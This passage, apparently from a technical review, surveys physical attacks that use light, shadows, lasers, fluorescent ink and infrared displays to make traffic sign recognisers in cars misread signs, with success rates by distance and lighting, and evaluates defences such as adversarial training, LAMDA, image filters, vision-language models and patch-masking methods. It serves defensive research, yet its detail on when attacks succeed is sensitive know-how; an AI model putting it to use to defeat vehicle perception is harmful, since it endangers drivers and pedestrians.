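The disc lies between the sign and the camera and sends its light straight to the sensor. In the example that Kühr and colleagues analysed, part of the disc's image reached the maximum value in all three colour channels. Software cannot recover the paint behind that part from the image, although the rest of the sign may be enough to identify it. This affects where to draw the boundary of D. A disc 30 centimetres wide covers much of a German speed limit sign and could hide the digits completely, in which case a defence cannot reasonably be expected to read the sign correctly. Smaller discs are a fairer test, and the 20-centimetre version still caused misreadings in most conditions.

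The main tests used 30-second videos of a stop sign and a "30" sign, filmed from each distance. The table gives the share of frames that two recognisers trained on GTSRB misread in indoor tests where a 30-centimetre display showed a full disc.

| Sign and recogniser | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, ResNet-50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop, ConvNeXt small | 41% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
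| "30", ResNet-50 | 3% | 77% | 100% | 56% |
| "30", ConvNeXt small | 4% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop, ResNet-50, display badly placed | 1% | 5% | 86% | 100% |
| Stop, ConvNeXt small, display badly placed | 0% | 0% | 1% | 63% |

With the lamps off, both recognisers read every frame in these tests correctly, so the light caused the errors, not the device. The most common wrong answer was "no vehicles", a German sign which is an empty white disc with a red border. A bright disc of light makes a speed limit sign look roughly like that, so the mistake is less surprising than the success rates make it seem.

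Kühr and colleagues tested the same recordings on ten more networks, making 12 in all: seven trained on GTSRB, three on ImageNet and two on COCO, another general photograph collection. Against the ten additional networks, the full disc on the stop sign succeeded in fewer than 9% of frames at 5 metres. At 20 metres it succeeded in every frame against eight of them, although one of those eight also made mistakes with the display off. At close range, the attack worked better on the speed limit sign, with at least 98% success at 5 metres against four of the five additional networks that could read it.

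The display was more effective close up in night tests under correctly adjusted car headlights. Against ResNet-50, the rate for the "30" sign at 5 metres rose from 3% to 100%. But when the display showed two sectors in front of the stop sign, ConvNeXt small misread only 0.2% of frames at 15 metres and 7% at 20 metres, because the exposure was too short to record the shape properly.

The drive-by tests took place in an indoor car park with a portable 15-centimetre display on the "30" sign. The car started 30 metres away and drove at up to 10 km/h. Over five runs, seven networks misread between 23% and 98% of frames. Five of them misread more than half of the frames on every run. A reported rate can therefore vary widely with the recogniser, even when the sign, camera and attack stay the same.

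A visible-light version of the attack does not need an infrared-sensitive camera, but it is noticeable. Blue, cyan and magenta discs in front of a stop sign caused a misreading in every frame from 5 to 20 metres, even at reduced brightness. Red, green and yellow discs were less reliable. At full brightness, the red disc failed completely at 5 and 15 metres but succeeded in every frame at 20.

### No shared image property

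The attacks differ in every property that a simple detector might look for. The table describes their usual form. Its entries for edges apply to a close view, since distance and a spreading beam blur the edges.

| Attack | Effect on light | Area | Edges | Over time | Visible to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected pattern | Adds | Part or whole | Sharp or smooth | Attacker can change it | Yes |
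| Laser line | Adds | Narrow line | Sharp | On or off | Yes |
| Shadow | Removes | Part | Fairly sharp | Moves with the sun | Yes |
| Infrared laser spot | Adds | Large spot | Smooth but grainy | On or off | No |
| Fluorescent ink | Adds | Small circles | Sharp | On or off | Yes, when lit |
| Retroreflective patch | Returns headlight beams | Part | Sharp | Varies with the headlights | Probably, at night |
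| Near-infrared squares | Adds around the squares | Whole | Sharp | On or off | No |
| Projection against several classifiers | Adds | Mostly the key areas | Often faint | Steady | Barely to clearly |
| Rotating infrared display | Adds | Disc or sectors | Sharp, with glare | Attacker can change it | No |
| Rotating visible display | Adds | Disc or sectors | Sharp, with glare | Attacker can change it | Yes |

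A detector that looks for unusually bright regions would miss shadows. It could also misjudge the near-infrared attack, in which most of the sign is bright and the unlit squares form the pattern. A defence that assumes a limit on patch size would not cover that attack either. Sharp edges are also an unreliable sign of an attack, because a laser spot can fade out gradually and ordinary signs have sharp letters and borders.

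A defence can use colour to narrow its search for only some attacks. Infrared shows up in only a few tints, but fluorescent ink comes in many colours and a shadow mainly darkens the existing paint. Changes over time can expose a light that someone switches on while the sign is in view, but not one that stays on the whole time.

The attacks also do not all follow the same physical model. Projectors and shadows change the light falling on the sign, retroreflective patches change how its surface reflects, and ink and displays emit light. A front-end defence that estimates the illumination and divides it out relies on an assumption that holds for shadows and weak projections but not for a glowing disc. In all the attacks, however, the sign underneath is still an ordinary road sign, with one of a limited number of designs. A defence could use knowledge of those designs without knowing anything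 about the light.

### Where the attacks stop working

Daylight is the clearest limit on attacks that add light. In digital tests by Zimmer and colleagues, attempts to turn a GTSRB speed limit into the lowest one succeeded 92% of the time at 2,000 lux but 41% at 4,000. Their physical tests stopped at 1,100 lux, far below the 18,000 lux of a sunny day. The limit depends partly on the lamp, since a weaker one in their first trials worked only up to 300 lux. Headlights made no significant difference at distances between 4 and 9 metres. European rules restrict how much light headlights may throw upwards, so a sign 2 metres high receives at most about 22 lux from 9 metres away.

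The main results for fluorescent ink come from low-light conditions, the retroreflective patch works mainly at night, and shadows are strongest in direct sunshine. A defence that has to work day and night therefore faces different attacks at different hours, and its developers could reasonably state separate limits for each.

The position of the light also affects whether an attack works. When Kühr and colleagues put the display over the letter "S" of a stop sign instead of in the position they had worked out, it almost never caused an error at 5 or 10 metres, though ResNet-50 still failed at 20 metres. Yuan and colleagues found the centre of the image most vulnerable to ink, but the signs in their image set are centred, which partly explains the result. A front-end defence that shifts or crops the image slightly might disrupt a badly placed attack, but it is unlikely to help much against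 a large disc.

Distance can help or hinder an attack. It weakens a projector's beam, but a camera further from the sign also records fewer pixels of it, which often helped the rotating display. At 50 km/h, a car covers the last 5 metres in about 0.36 seconds, so a recogniser that reads a stop sign correctly only at that range reads it too late. The moving tests with infrared went no faster than 30 km/h, so they don't show what would happen on a main road.

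An infrared filter on the camera blocks some of these attacks entirely. With such a filter on the same camera, both of the main networks read every image of the sign correctly while the rotating infrared display was running. Sources disagree about how many cars have one. Yuan and colleagues cite research organisations and manufacturers for the claim that most commercial cameras do. Zimmer and colleagues say that modern vehicles often do not, and name Mobileye and Mercedes among the suppliers whose systems stay sensitive to near-infrared. Both claims may be true, because the first is about cameras in general and the second is about cameras in cars. A developer can check whether a particular car's camera has the filter. The filter would not stop attacks that use fluorescent ink or visible displays.

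There is less evidence from cars on sale. Yuan and colleagues filmed with a Tesla's cameras, and the two infrared studies used separate cameras, but all three groups ran the images through recognition networks they chose themselves. The printed patches that Wang and colleagues tried on commercial systems mostly failed. However, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* later reported a 97% success rate on the systems of two leading car brands, using printed images that people see as logos or graffiti but the software classifies as traffic signs. According to the paper, earlier attacks transferred poorly because their patterns were fitted too closely to the model used to design them. The low success rate that Wang and colleagues measured was therefore not a lasting property of commercial systems, and it would be unwise to rely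 on poor transfer to protect against light attacks.

Wang and colleagues found that three of four car models remember signs they have detected. This memory may offer better protection, at least against attempts to hide a sign. If fluorescent ink hides a sign in 87.81% of frames and the failures are independent, the chance of hiding it in all of 30 successive frames is only about 2%. Real frames resemble each other, which makes a long run of successes more likely, and a car may need several detections before it accepts a sign. Even so, an attack that hides a sign in most frames can still have a low success rate per journey. Memory might help an attacker who makes a car misread a sign, because a car that accepts a false speed limit could keep it after the light has gone out. Wang and colleagues tested only hidden signs, however.

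## Retraining the recogniser and applying simple image filters

Adversarial training, which trains the recogniser on attacked signs, is the most widely used defence against attacks on image recognition. It requires examples of attacks and changes the recogniser's weights, so it fails the first two conditions for a universal defence. Its results still show how much protection a recogniser can gain when its developers can change it.

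### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on clean images as small as possible:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of L(f_θ(x), y)

Adversarial training adds an attacker to the problem:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [maximum over d in D of L(f_θ(A(x, d)), y)]

The developers solve this min-max problem by alternating between the two sides:

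1. They keep the weights fixed and search for the attack d that raises the loss most on each training image.
2. They keep those attacks fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images.
3. They search for new attacks, because the old ones may no longer work against the new weights.

The formula includes the set D, so developers must be able to generate the attacks they want to resist. If D contains only shadows, training does not reward the recogniser for reading signs lit by a projector. Developers could also train a front-end module this way and leave the recogniser frozen, which would meet the second condition but not the first.

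The search in step 1 is slow. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, needed an average of 127 queries to find a successful shadow for a GTSRB sign. At that rate, one pass through 39,209 training images would take about five million extra runs of the network. They therefore added a shadow of random position and depth to each training image instead. This replaces the maximum in the formula with an average over random attacks.

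Retraining lowered the success rate of the full shadow attack from 90.5% to 74.4% on GTSRB and from 98.3% to 59.1% on LISA. The shadows reduced lightness to 43% of its original value, the average in a collection of shadow photographs. The attack also needed more queries, about 465 instead of 127 on GTSRB and 850 instead of 91 on LISA. Clean accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points on both datasets. Most attacks still succeeded, even though the training had covered exactly this kind of attack.

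Lovisotto and colleagues obtained much better figures against their projector, without using projections in training. They used the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by a fixed amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

attacked image = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

At 120 lux, the success rate of the projections fell from almost 100% to 20% on the GTSRB network and to 0.06% on the LISA network. The LISA network misread fewer than 1% of frames at all five light levels. On the GTSRB network at 300 lux, the rate fell only from 57% to 48%. Clean accuracy fell by about 0.4 points on both networks.

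The test method probably explains much of the difference between these results and those for shadows. Lovisotto and colleagues replayed videos of projections designed for the original networks, and they acknowledge that they did not test an adaptive attack. By contrast, Zhong and colleagues designed new shadows for the retrained networks.

Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, retrained an object detector on 50 printed-style patches designed to hide objects from it. The success rate of those patches fell from 62% to 16%, but new patches generated against the retrained detector succeeded 59% of the time. The detector had mostly learned to resist the patches it had seen. These were digital tests on everyday objects, but they show why testing with old attack images can greatly overstate what retraining achieves.

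An attacker can also vary the light in many ways. In *Adversarial Laser Beam*, Duan, Mao and colleagues describe a laser line by its wavelength, angle, position, width and intensity. They found that simulated lines misled a network on 95.1% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and that the colour of the line affected the mistakes. For example, a yellow line across a king snake made the network classify the snake as corn. Training on lines of a few colours might therefore leave the recogniser vulnerable to other colours.

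Retraining can reduce clean accuracy more than it did in the shadow and projector experiments. In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) used the shadow attack only for testing, not for training. Adversarial training raised the accuracy of the sign classifier YOLOv5-cls on attacked images from 56% to 69% but lowered its clean accuracy from 95% to 74%. A second network, ViT-small, improved from 23% to 60% on attacked images and fell from 96% to 68% on clean ones. After retraining, both networks misread more than a quarter of clean signs, which is too many for use in a car.

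### LAMDA: training with descriptions of signs

MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé introduced LAMDA (Language-Anchored Model for Direction Alignment) in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* to make a recogniser more robust without showing it any attacks. A written description of a sign, such as "octagonal red sign; mandatory stop", stays the same whatever light falls on the sign. If training ties the recogniser's internal features to such descriptions, a shadow may have less effect on those features.

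Before training, the researchers gave training images of each sign class to NVILA, an existing vision-language model that answers written prompts about images. They asked it for one sentence about the shape, colours, border, background and any symbols or text. OpenCLIP, another existing model, which represents text and images in the same vector space, then converted these descriptions into vectors. The researchers averaged the vectors for each class and scaled them to length 1. They did the same with the class names, such as "speed limit 50", so each class had a description vector e and a name vector n. Both stay fixed during training.

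The recogniser then learns from clean images with three losses:

total loss = L_class + λ × L_align + μ × L_proto

L_class is the ordinary classification loss, and λ and μ set the weights of the two additions. For L_align, a small extra network called an adapter converts the recogniser's image features into a vector t, also of length 1. The training software compares t with the description of every class c:

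score(c) = (t · e_c) / τ

The product t · e_c is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The constant τ controls how much small differences count. L_align falls when the description of the correct class scores higher than the others, so lowering it pulls the image features towards that description.

L_proto uses the similarity between class names. In ordinary training, the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others, so confusing "50" with "60" counts as no closer than confusing "50" with "no entry". For a sign of class y, LAMDA gives every class c a graded target:

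q(c) = σ((n_y · n_c) / τₚ)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and τₚ is another constant. In an invented example with τₚ = 0.5, the name "speed limit 50" has similarity 1 to itself, 0.9 to "speed limit 60" and 0.5 to "no entry". The targets are then 0.88, 0.86 and 0.73. L_proto pushes the recogniser's output towards these values.

After training, the developers discard the adapter and the text vectors. The finished recogniser has the same structure and speed as an ordinary one, so this method adds no delay in the car. However, LAMDA does not meet the condition that the recogniser stay frozen.

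The researchers tested LAMDA with four networks. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 are convolutional networks, which combine small local patterns in an image, while Swin-T and ViT-B/16 are transformers, which compare parts of the image with each other. The "light" attack in the table simulates interference from sunlight, headlights and reflections. Each cell gives the percentages of attacked signs read correctly after ordinary training and after LAMDA.

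| Image set and network | Light | Shadow | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 75.8 → 79.4 | 61.4 → 73.9 | 50.4 → 54.8 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-34 | 73.8 → 76.1 | 56.7 → 65.9 | 55.3 → 60.4 |
| GTSRB, Swin-T | 75.6 → 76.6 | 71.1 → 74.4 | 66.9 → 69.1 |
| GTSRB, ViT-B/16 | 71.1 → 75.4 | 68.1 → 76.3 | 58.9 → 60.8 |
| LISA, ResNet-18 | 48.4 → 50.9 | 61.6 → 66.3 | 51.5 → 55.1 |
| LISA, ResNet-34 | 42.3 → 55.5 | 58.4 → 64.8 | 56.8 → 64.6 |
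| LISA, Swin-T | 40.8 → 52.1 | 60.5 → 65.1 | 53.0 → 55.1 |
| LISA, ViT-B/16 | 43.3 → 44.7 | 60.2 → 70.3 | 43.6 → 46.5 |

LAMDA improved every result in the table, which none of the nine other defences in the study did. Clean accuracy also rose in seven of the eight cases and fell by 0.2 points in the other. But error rates remained high. In the best case for shadows, the networks still misread about one attacked sign in four, and under the light attack on LISA they misread 45% to 55%.

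The text seems to matter. When the researchers replaced the sign descriptions and names with irrelevant text, ResNet-18's accuracy under shadow on GTSRB fell 6.4 points below that of ordinary training, instead of rising 12.5 points above it. The two extra losses also worked much better together than alone, when L_align added 3.0 points and L_proto added 4.9. Raising the weights λ and μ to 2 reduced accuracy below that of ordinary training, both on clean images and under the light attack.

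Some of the improvement on GTSRB may come from better training in general. The two ResNets had the lowest clean accuracy after ordinary training, at about 96%, and their accuracy under shadow improved the most. With LAMDA, all four networks reached 99.99% on clean GTSRB signs. Better general training cannot explain the results on LISA, where the ordinary networks already classified at least 98.5% of clean signs correctly and accuracy under the light attack still rose by up to 13.2 points.

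The biggest weakness of the evidence is that the researchers used only transfer attacks, designed against one fixed network for each image set. With ordinary training, ResNet-18 still read 61.4% of the shadowed GTSRB signs correctly, whereas when Zhong and colleagues attacked a network directly, it resisted the attack on only 9.5%. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it suggests that a direct attack on a LAMDA-trained recogniser could do far more damage. The researchers left adaptive attacks to future work. They also excluded adversarial training because they compared only methods that train on clean images, so the study cannot show whether LAMDA or adversarial training works better.

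The physical test used printed patches rather than light. The researchers stuck two paper bars on a "speed limit 35" sign, covering about 19% of its surface, and photographed it from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres. The four ordinary networks gave 6 correct readings out of 16, and the LAMDA versions gave 12. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one sign and one type of patch, and 4.58 metres is a very short distance for a moving car.

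The claim that LAMDA is patch-agnostic also needs a small qualification. The networks were trained without attacked images, but the researchers compared eight combinations of λ and μ on attacked images and highlighted the best. If they used that comparison to choose the final values, the design relied partly on knowledge of the attacks.

### Simple image filters

A carmaker with a frozen recogniser cannot use LAMDA, but it can change the image before recognition. The same study compared six defences that change the image and three that alter ordinary training. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no defence. The first two columns of figures are for ResNet-18 on GTSRB, and the last two show the range across all eight combinations of network and image set.

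| Defence | What it does | Light | Shadow | Light, range | Shadow, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Discards fine detail by compressing the image | −4.6 | −11.8 | −4.6 to +1.7 | −11.8 to +7.2 |
| Bit-depth reduction | Rounds brightness to fewer levels | −0.2 | −0.3 | −4.7 to +3.7 | −2.9 to +8.0 |
| Median filtering | Replaces each pixel with the median of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood | −7.5 | −12.8 | −9.4 to −0.5 | −12.8 to +1.8 |
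| Histogram equalisation | Spreads out brightness values to increase contrast | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.3 to +5.2 | 0.0 to +4.5 |
| Random resizing | Resizes the image at random and pads it to the original size | −8.3 | −29.4 | −12.3 to −0.1 | −29.4 to −1.4 |
| Randomised smoothing | Combines the answers for several noisy copies | −6.8 | −11.7 | −25.7 to +1.8 | −60.8 to +9.7 |
| Label smoothing | Trains with less certain targets | −3.7 | −3.7 | −32.7 to +1.6 | −37.8 to +4.4 |
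| Gaussian transformation | Adds blur or noise to training images | −7.1 | −12.6 | −21.6 to +9.0 | −23.3 to +0.8 |
| Dropout | Switches off random parts of the network during training | −1.1 | −8.3 | −28.1 to 0.0 | −28.8 to +2.3 |

Most of these defences made the recogniser worse at reading attacked signs. Median filtering and random resizing reduced accuracy under the light attack in all eight cases. Random resizing also lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on clean GTSRB signs by 22 points, and randomised smoothing lowered its accuracy on clean LISA signs by 72 points. The researchers tried several settings for each defence and reported the best one, so poor settings are unlikely to explain all of these drops.

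Some filters helped in particular cases. Bit-depth reduction added 8.0 points under shadow for ViT-B/16 on LISA but lost 2.9 points for the same type of network on GTSRB. For ResNet-18 on GTSRB, JPEG compression added 8.7 points against printed patches but lost 11.8 under shadow. A filter that works against printed patches may therefore be harmful against light.

Histogram equalisation has the best results of the six, but they need checking. For the two ResNets on GTSRB, the study reports changes of plus or minus 0.001 points, less than the effect of one image in a test set of about 10,000. JPEG compression lost 11.786 points under shadow with ResNet-18 in this study, and MohajerAnsari and colleagues had reported a loss of 11.79 with YOLOv5-cls. Several other entries for different networks match in the same way. These matches are unlikely to be chance, so it would be unwise to rely on the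 exact figures until another group has repeated the tests.

Lovisotto and colleagues also found random resizing useless against real projections. On the GTSRB network at 120 lux, it reduced the attack success rate only from 99.96% to 99.55%, because they had already optimised the projections to withstand random changes to the image. At 600 lux, resizing raised the error rate from 13% to 51% because it made the network itself less accurate.

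### Why these filters miss light and shadow

Many digital attacks add fine noise, in which neighbouring pixels change in different directions. Filters can remove much of this noise because real objects usually have larger smooth areas. But a shadow or a broad beam of light changes neighbouring pixels together, so it looks like part of the scene.

For median filtering, a short formula shows the problem. If every pixel in a neighbourhood is multiplied by the same factor k, the median is multiplied by k as well:

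median(k × pixels) = k × median(pixels)

The filter therefore leaves the inside of a shadow as dark as before and mainly changes edges and small details, including the digits that the recogniser needs. JPEG compression has a similar effect. It stores each block of 8 by 8 pixels as an average brightness plus patterns of increasing fineness, and saves space by recording the fine patterns less accurately. A shadow mostly changes the averages, which JPEG preserves well.

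Bit-depth reduction can make a shadow more harmful because rounding can remove some of the faint contrast that another method could have amplified. In the earlier example, a shadow darkened letters from 210 to 84 and their background from 90 to 36. With eight brightness levels, each 32 steps wide, the letters are four levels above the background in the clean image but only one level above it in shadow.

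Histogram equalisation acts on broad changes in brightness. Its basic form ranks all the pixels from dark to bright and spreads the ranks over the available range, so it can largely undo a shadow that darkens the whole sign evenly. But when a shadow covers half the sign, the white letters in the shade have a brightness of 84 and the coloured background in the sun has a brightness of 90. Equalisation preserves that order, so the letters stay darker than the sunlit background. To correct this, a filter would have to find the edge of the shadow and treat the two sides differently.

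Light can also add misleading colour. Duan and colleagues attribute some errors to the laser's colour, which gives the network a new cue, and others to features the network associates with light sources such as candles. A filter that only smooths the image does not remove the colour or these features.

### Vision-language models as recognisers

LAMDA grew out of the finding that large vision-language models seemed to cope better with shadows than ordinary recognisers. MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested six such models on GTSRB with the prompt "Identify this traffic sign." Without further training, the models named between 1% and 31% of clean signs correctly. Training each model on clean sign images raised accuracy to between 88% and 99%.

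Under the shadow attack, these models still read 80% to 87% of signs correctly, compared with 56% for YOLOv5-cls and 23% for ViT-small. When the researchers trained one model for signs, lane keeping and vehicle detection, the best result under shadow was 91%. The average loss under attack of less than 8% given in the abstract covers all three tasks. For models trained only on signs, the loss was between 8.6 and 15.8 points.

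The researchers call this robustness inherent, but this overstates the evidence. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that a camouflage pattern designed to mislead such models succeeded in 78% of cases from 5 metres and 56% from 10 metres. These figures are for camouflage, so they do not predict how well a projector would work, but they show that vision-language models are vulnerable to patterns designed against them.

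A replacement recogniser would also need more time and computing power to run. MohajerAnsari and colleagues give 100 milliseconds as the usual upper limit for a car's perception software. LLaVA-7B, one of the six models, took 851 milliseconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 12 metres. NVILA, released in late 2024, took 80 milliseconds, within the limit. Both models ran on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor far more powerful than most car hardware. The six models also need between 6 and 26 gigabytes of storage.

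Reducing the numerical precision of LLaVA-7B made it slower, although lower precision usually makes a model smaller and is often expected to make it faster. The time rose to 2.2 seconds at 8-bit precision and 11.7 seconds at 4-bit. The researchers suspect that extra operations needed to preserve accuracy caused the delay.

The researchers also suggest running a vision-language model alongside the existing recogniser and passing both answers to the car's planning software. This would leave the recogniser unchanged, but the planning software would need a rule for choosing between conflicting answers. They tested the models only separately.

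## Finding and masking the attacked region

Image filters change every part of a sign, whether or not an attacker has touched it. Researchers working on printed patches have developed a more selective approach, in which software finds the suspicious region, blanks it out and passes the rest of the image to the recogniser. This is a front-end defence, so the recogniser can stay frozen. In a formula:

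repaired image = M × image + (1 − M) × filler

The mask M is 1 for every pixel the software keeps and 0 for every pixel it removes. The software usually fills the removed pixels with black or an average colour.

Choosing M is the hard part. Software that does not know the patch's pattern must look for a property that patches share and ordinary scenes lack. PatchZero relies on strong texture, PAD on independence from the surroundings, and Concept-Based Masking on dominance over the recogniser's output. Their developers did not test any of these methods on light patches, so the judgements below about shadows, glare and projections are inferences from how each method works.

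### PatchZero and strong texture

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *PatchZero*, start from the observation that adversarial patches tend to be densely patterned, with textures and colours that are rare in photographs. They trained a second network, the patch detector, to find such patterns:

1. The detector estimates for each pixel the probability that nobody has altered it.
2. A threshold of 0.5 turns these probabilities into a mask. The software then enlarges the masked area by a few pixels, because the detector sometimes misses the edge of a patch.
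3. The software fills the masked area with the average pixel value of the image set.
4. The unchanged recogniser classifies the result.

Half of the training images were clean, and the rest were attacked with patches of random size and position. At first the attacks targeted only the recogniser. Once the detector had begun to work, Xu and colleagues switched to adaptive attacks against both networks and generated new ones at every training step. The threshold in step 2 normally blocks the gradient these attacks need, so they replaced the threshold with a smooth curve when calculating the attacks.

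The table shows accuracy on two image sets. The patches covered 2% of each ImageNet photograph and 9% of each image in RESISC-45, a set of aerial and satellite scenes. The "perfect mask" column shows accuracy when the software is given the exact location of the patch.

| Image set and attack | Clean, no defence | Attacked, no defence | PatchZero | PatchZero, adaptive attack | Perfect mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
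| ImageNet, Masked PGD | 81.6% | 14.4% | 75.6% | 55.5% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet, Masked AutoPGD | 81.6% | 9.4% | 76.8% | 70.0% | 81.3% |
| RESISC-45, Masked PGD | 92.9% | 3.0% | 87.5% | 81.2% | 87.8% |
| RESISC-45, Masked AutoPGD | 92.9% | 1.7% | 85.0% | 76.4% | 87.2% |

PatchZero barely changed clean accuracy. It was also fast, taking 12 minutes to process the 50,000 ImageNet validation images on one graphics card (about 14 milliseconds per image), compared with 8 minutes for the recogniser alone. But even with a perfect mask, accuracy fell by about five percentage points when the patch covered 9% of the image, because the patch hid part of the scene. The loss would be much larger for light that covers half a sign.

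PatchZero does not retrain the recogniser, but it trains its detector on attack patches, so it fails the condition that developers fit nothing to the attacks. Xu and colleagues found that a detector trained on Masked AutoPGD patches restored accuracy to 81.1% against that attack but only to 67.0% against Masked Carlini-Wagner patches. Training on Carlini-Wagner patches raised the second figure to 77.4%. The researchers suggest that Carlini-Wagner patches look more natural, and that a detector trained on subtle patches also works on conspicuous ones. In one failure case, the detector missed a patch whose texture resembled the background.

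A shadow is even subtler because it reduces the contrast in the area it covers. Smooth glare also adds no texture, and saturation removes any texture that was there. Projected graffiti and the near-infrared squares have sharp edges, so a detector trained on similar patterns might find them. But if such a pattern covers the whole sign, masking it correctly removes the sign as well.

Developers could train the detector on shadows and projections instead. It would then depend on knowledge of those attacks, and it might still confuse an attacker's shadow with a building's.

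### PAD and independence from the surroundings

Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, wanted a defence that needs no attack examples and no training. PAD, short for Patch-Agnostic Defense, relies on two properties that they consider inherent in all adversarial patches. The first, semantic independence, means that the surroundings provide no information about what is in the patch. To measure it, PAD uses mutual information:

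I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B)

H(A) is the uncertainty about the pixel values in window A, and H(A | B) is the uncertainty that remains once those in a neighbouring window B are known. If knowing B does not reduce the uncertainty about A, the difference H(A) − H(A | B) is zero. PAD moves a window across the image, calculates this difference using each neighbouring window (above, below, left and right) as B, and averages the results.

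The other property, spatial heterogeneity, means that the patch differs from the rest of the image in quality because it has a different origin. PAD compresses the image again as a JPEG at several quality settings and calculates how much each pixel changes:

D = average over colour channels of (value before − value after)²

Recompressing an image changes a region least when the new compression setting is close to the one used on that region before. A patch pasted in from another file can therefore change more or less than its surroundings.

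PAD combines the two measurements as follows:

1. It scales both maps to the range from 0 to 255 and averages them with equal weight.
2. It deletes all values below the 80th percentile of that image, then removes small specks and fills small gaps.
3. The Segment Anything Model, an existing network that divides images into regions, supplies the outlines of everything in the picture.
4. PAD blacks out every region in which the remaining suspicious pixels make up more than half the area.

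PAD's published formulas use average mutual information as the measure of suspicion and then delete the lowest values, which would keep the windows most closely related to their neighbours. The description presumably omits a step that reverses the scale, so a developer rebuilding PAD should check the published code.

Jing and colleagues tested PAD with object detectors on 288 photographs of pedestrians, using 11 patches and the same settings throughout. They measured mean average precision, which rises when a detector finds more of the real objects with fewer false alarms. For the detector Faster R-CNN, PAD raised the score from 3.8% to 96.3% against the larger of two noise patches. Against six natural-looking patches, PAD raised scores from a range of 48% to 74% to a range of 68% to 89%. The weakest result was for the detector YOLOv5s against one of these six patches, where the score rose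 only from 36% to 42%. In the same tests, scores on unpatched photographs changed by less than half a percentage point.

PAD also reduced the attack success rate to 2.27% on APRICOT, a public collection of indoor and outdoor photographs of printed patches. A separate benchmark, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), found that PAD remained robust under an adaptive attack. Of the three methods, PAD comes closest to being patch-agnostic for printed patches.

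Neither property transfers well to light. Light on a sign passes through the same lens, sensor and compression as the rest of the scene, so the attacked area has no separate processing history for recompression to reveal. Jing and colleagues expect this cue to weaken even for printed patches photographed with their surroundings. If the TSR software receives uncompressed camera frames, there is no earlier compression to detect.

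Mutual information has a different problem. It depends on which values occur together, not on how bright they are. Suppose a shadow multiplies every pixel in window A by 0.4. Apart from small effects of rounding,

I(0.4 × A; B) = I(A; B)

so the measure barely registers the shadow, except in windows that cross its edge. Even light from a projector also multiplies the pixel values, this time by a factor above 1, and has equally little effect until pixels start to clip. A fully saturated window has a mutual information of zero with every neighbour, but so does any other uniform area, such as a blank panel.

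An ordinary traffic sign is also largely independent of its surroundings. For example, the number on a speed limit sign cannot be inferred from the trees behind it. Photographs of pedestrians cannot show whether PAD would mistake genuine signs for patches. If a projection covered a whole sign, PAD might black out the entire sign, causing it to be missed instead of misread. If PAD received only a tightly cropped image of the sign, the percentile rule would mark only about a fifth of the pixels as suspicious, too few to outline a projection that covers most of the image.

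### Concept-Based Masking and dominance over the output

A patch that covers 2% of a photograph but determines its class must have far more influence than its size suggests. *Concept-Based Masking* (Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) uses this influence to suppress the patch without finding its outline. The idea is almost as old as the attack. According to *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022), the inventors of the adversarial patch claimed in 2017 that it would become the most salient feature of the image, but this claim did not hold up.

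The method has a preparation stage and a stage that runs on each new image:

1. For each class, the developers collect images that the recogniser assigns to it and record the activations in one of its inner layers.
2. CRAFT, an existing method for explaining neural networks, splits these activations into a small number of recurring components called concepts. It approximates each activation as a sum of concepts with no negative weights.
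3. A statistical measure, the Sobol index, ranks the concepts by how much of the variation in the recogniser's output they account for.
4. When a new image arrives, the software takes the two most important concepts for the predicted class. It finds the 5% of pixels where each is most active and blurs them, so it changes at most 10% of the image.

Mehrotra and colleagues tested their method with a ResNet-50 network on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They counted only images on which the attack had succeeded, so accuracy without a defence was zero. With the defence, the network classified 94.4% of the images correctly when the patch covered 1% of the area, 96.0% at 2% and 95.9% at 3%. On clean images, it kept 97.9% of its original predictions.

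Blurring 2% of the pixels per concept instead of 5% reduced accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image from 96.0% to 57.2%. Using four or five concepts reduced accuracy on clean images. Mehrotra and colleagues chose these settings after seeing results on attacked images, so the method is partly tuned to patches covering 1% to 3% of an image. They left adaptive attacks to future work and acknowledged that a patch could manipulate the concept activations. They describe the classifier as a black box, but the method reads its inner activations, so a carmaker could not use it with a classifier whose internals are inaccessible.

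Looking for the region that dominates the recogniser's output is an unreliable way to find light patches. A shadow can cause an error by weakening the features that the recogniser normally uses, without adding a strong new one. A bright disc from the rotating display may well dominate the output, but a disc over the middle of a sign covers much more than 10% of the image. Blurring, like median filtering, leaves broad shadow or glare in place.

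The method could also make clean speed limit signs harder to recognize. Their digits are probably among the most influential parts of the image, and the method would blur them. Imagenette is a poor test of this risk because its ten classes look very different from one another.

### PatchCleanser's two rounds of masks

Instead of searching for a suspicious property, Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, try masks all over the image. They choose the masks so that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is. The difficulty is to know which one, because the recogniser may give different answers under different masks. Their rule, with 36 masks, is as follows:

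1. Classify the image 36 times, with one mask in place each time.
2. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
3. Otherwise, take each mask that led to a minority answer, leave it in place and add each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask.
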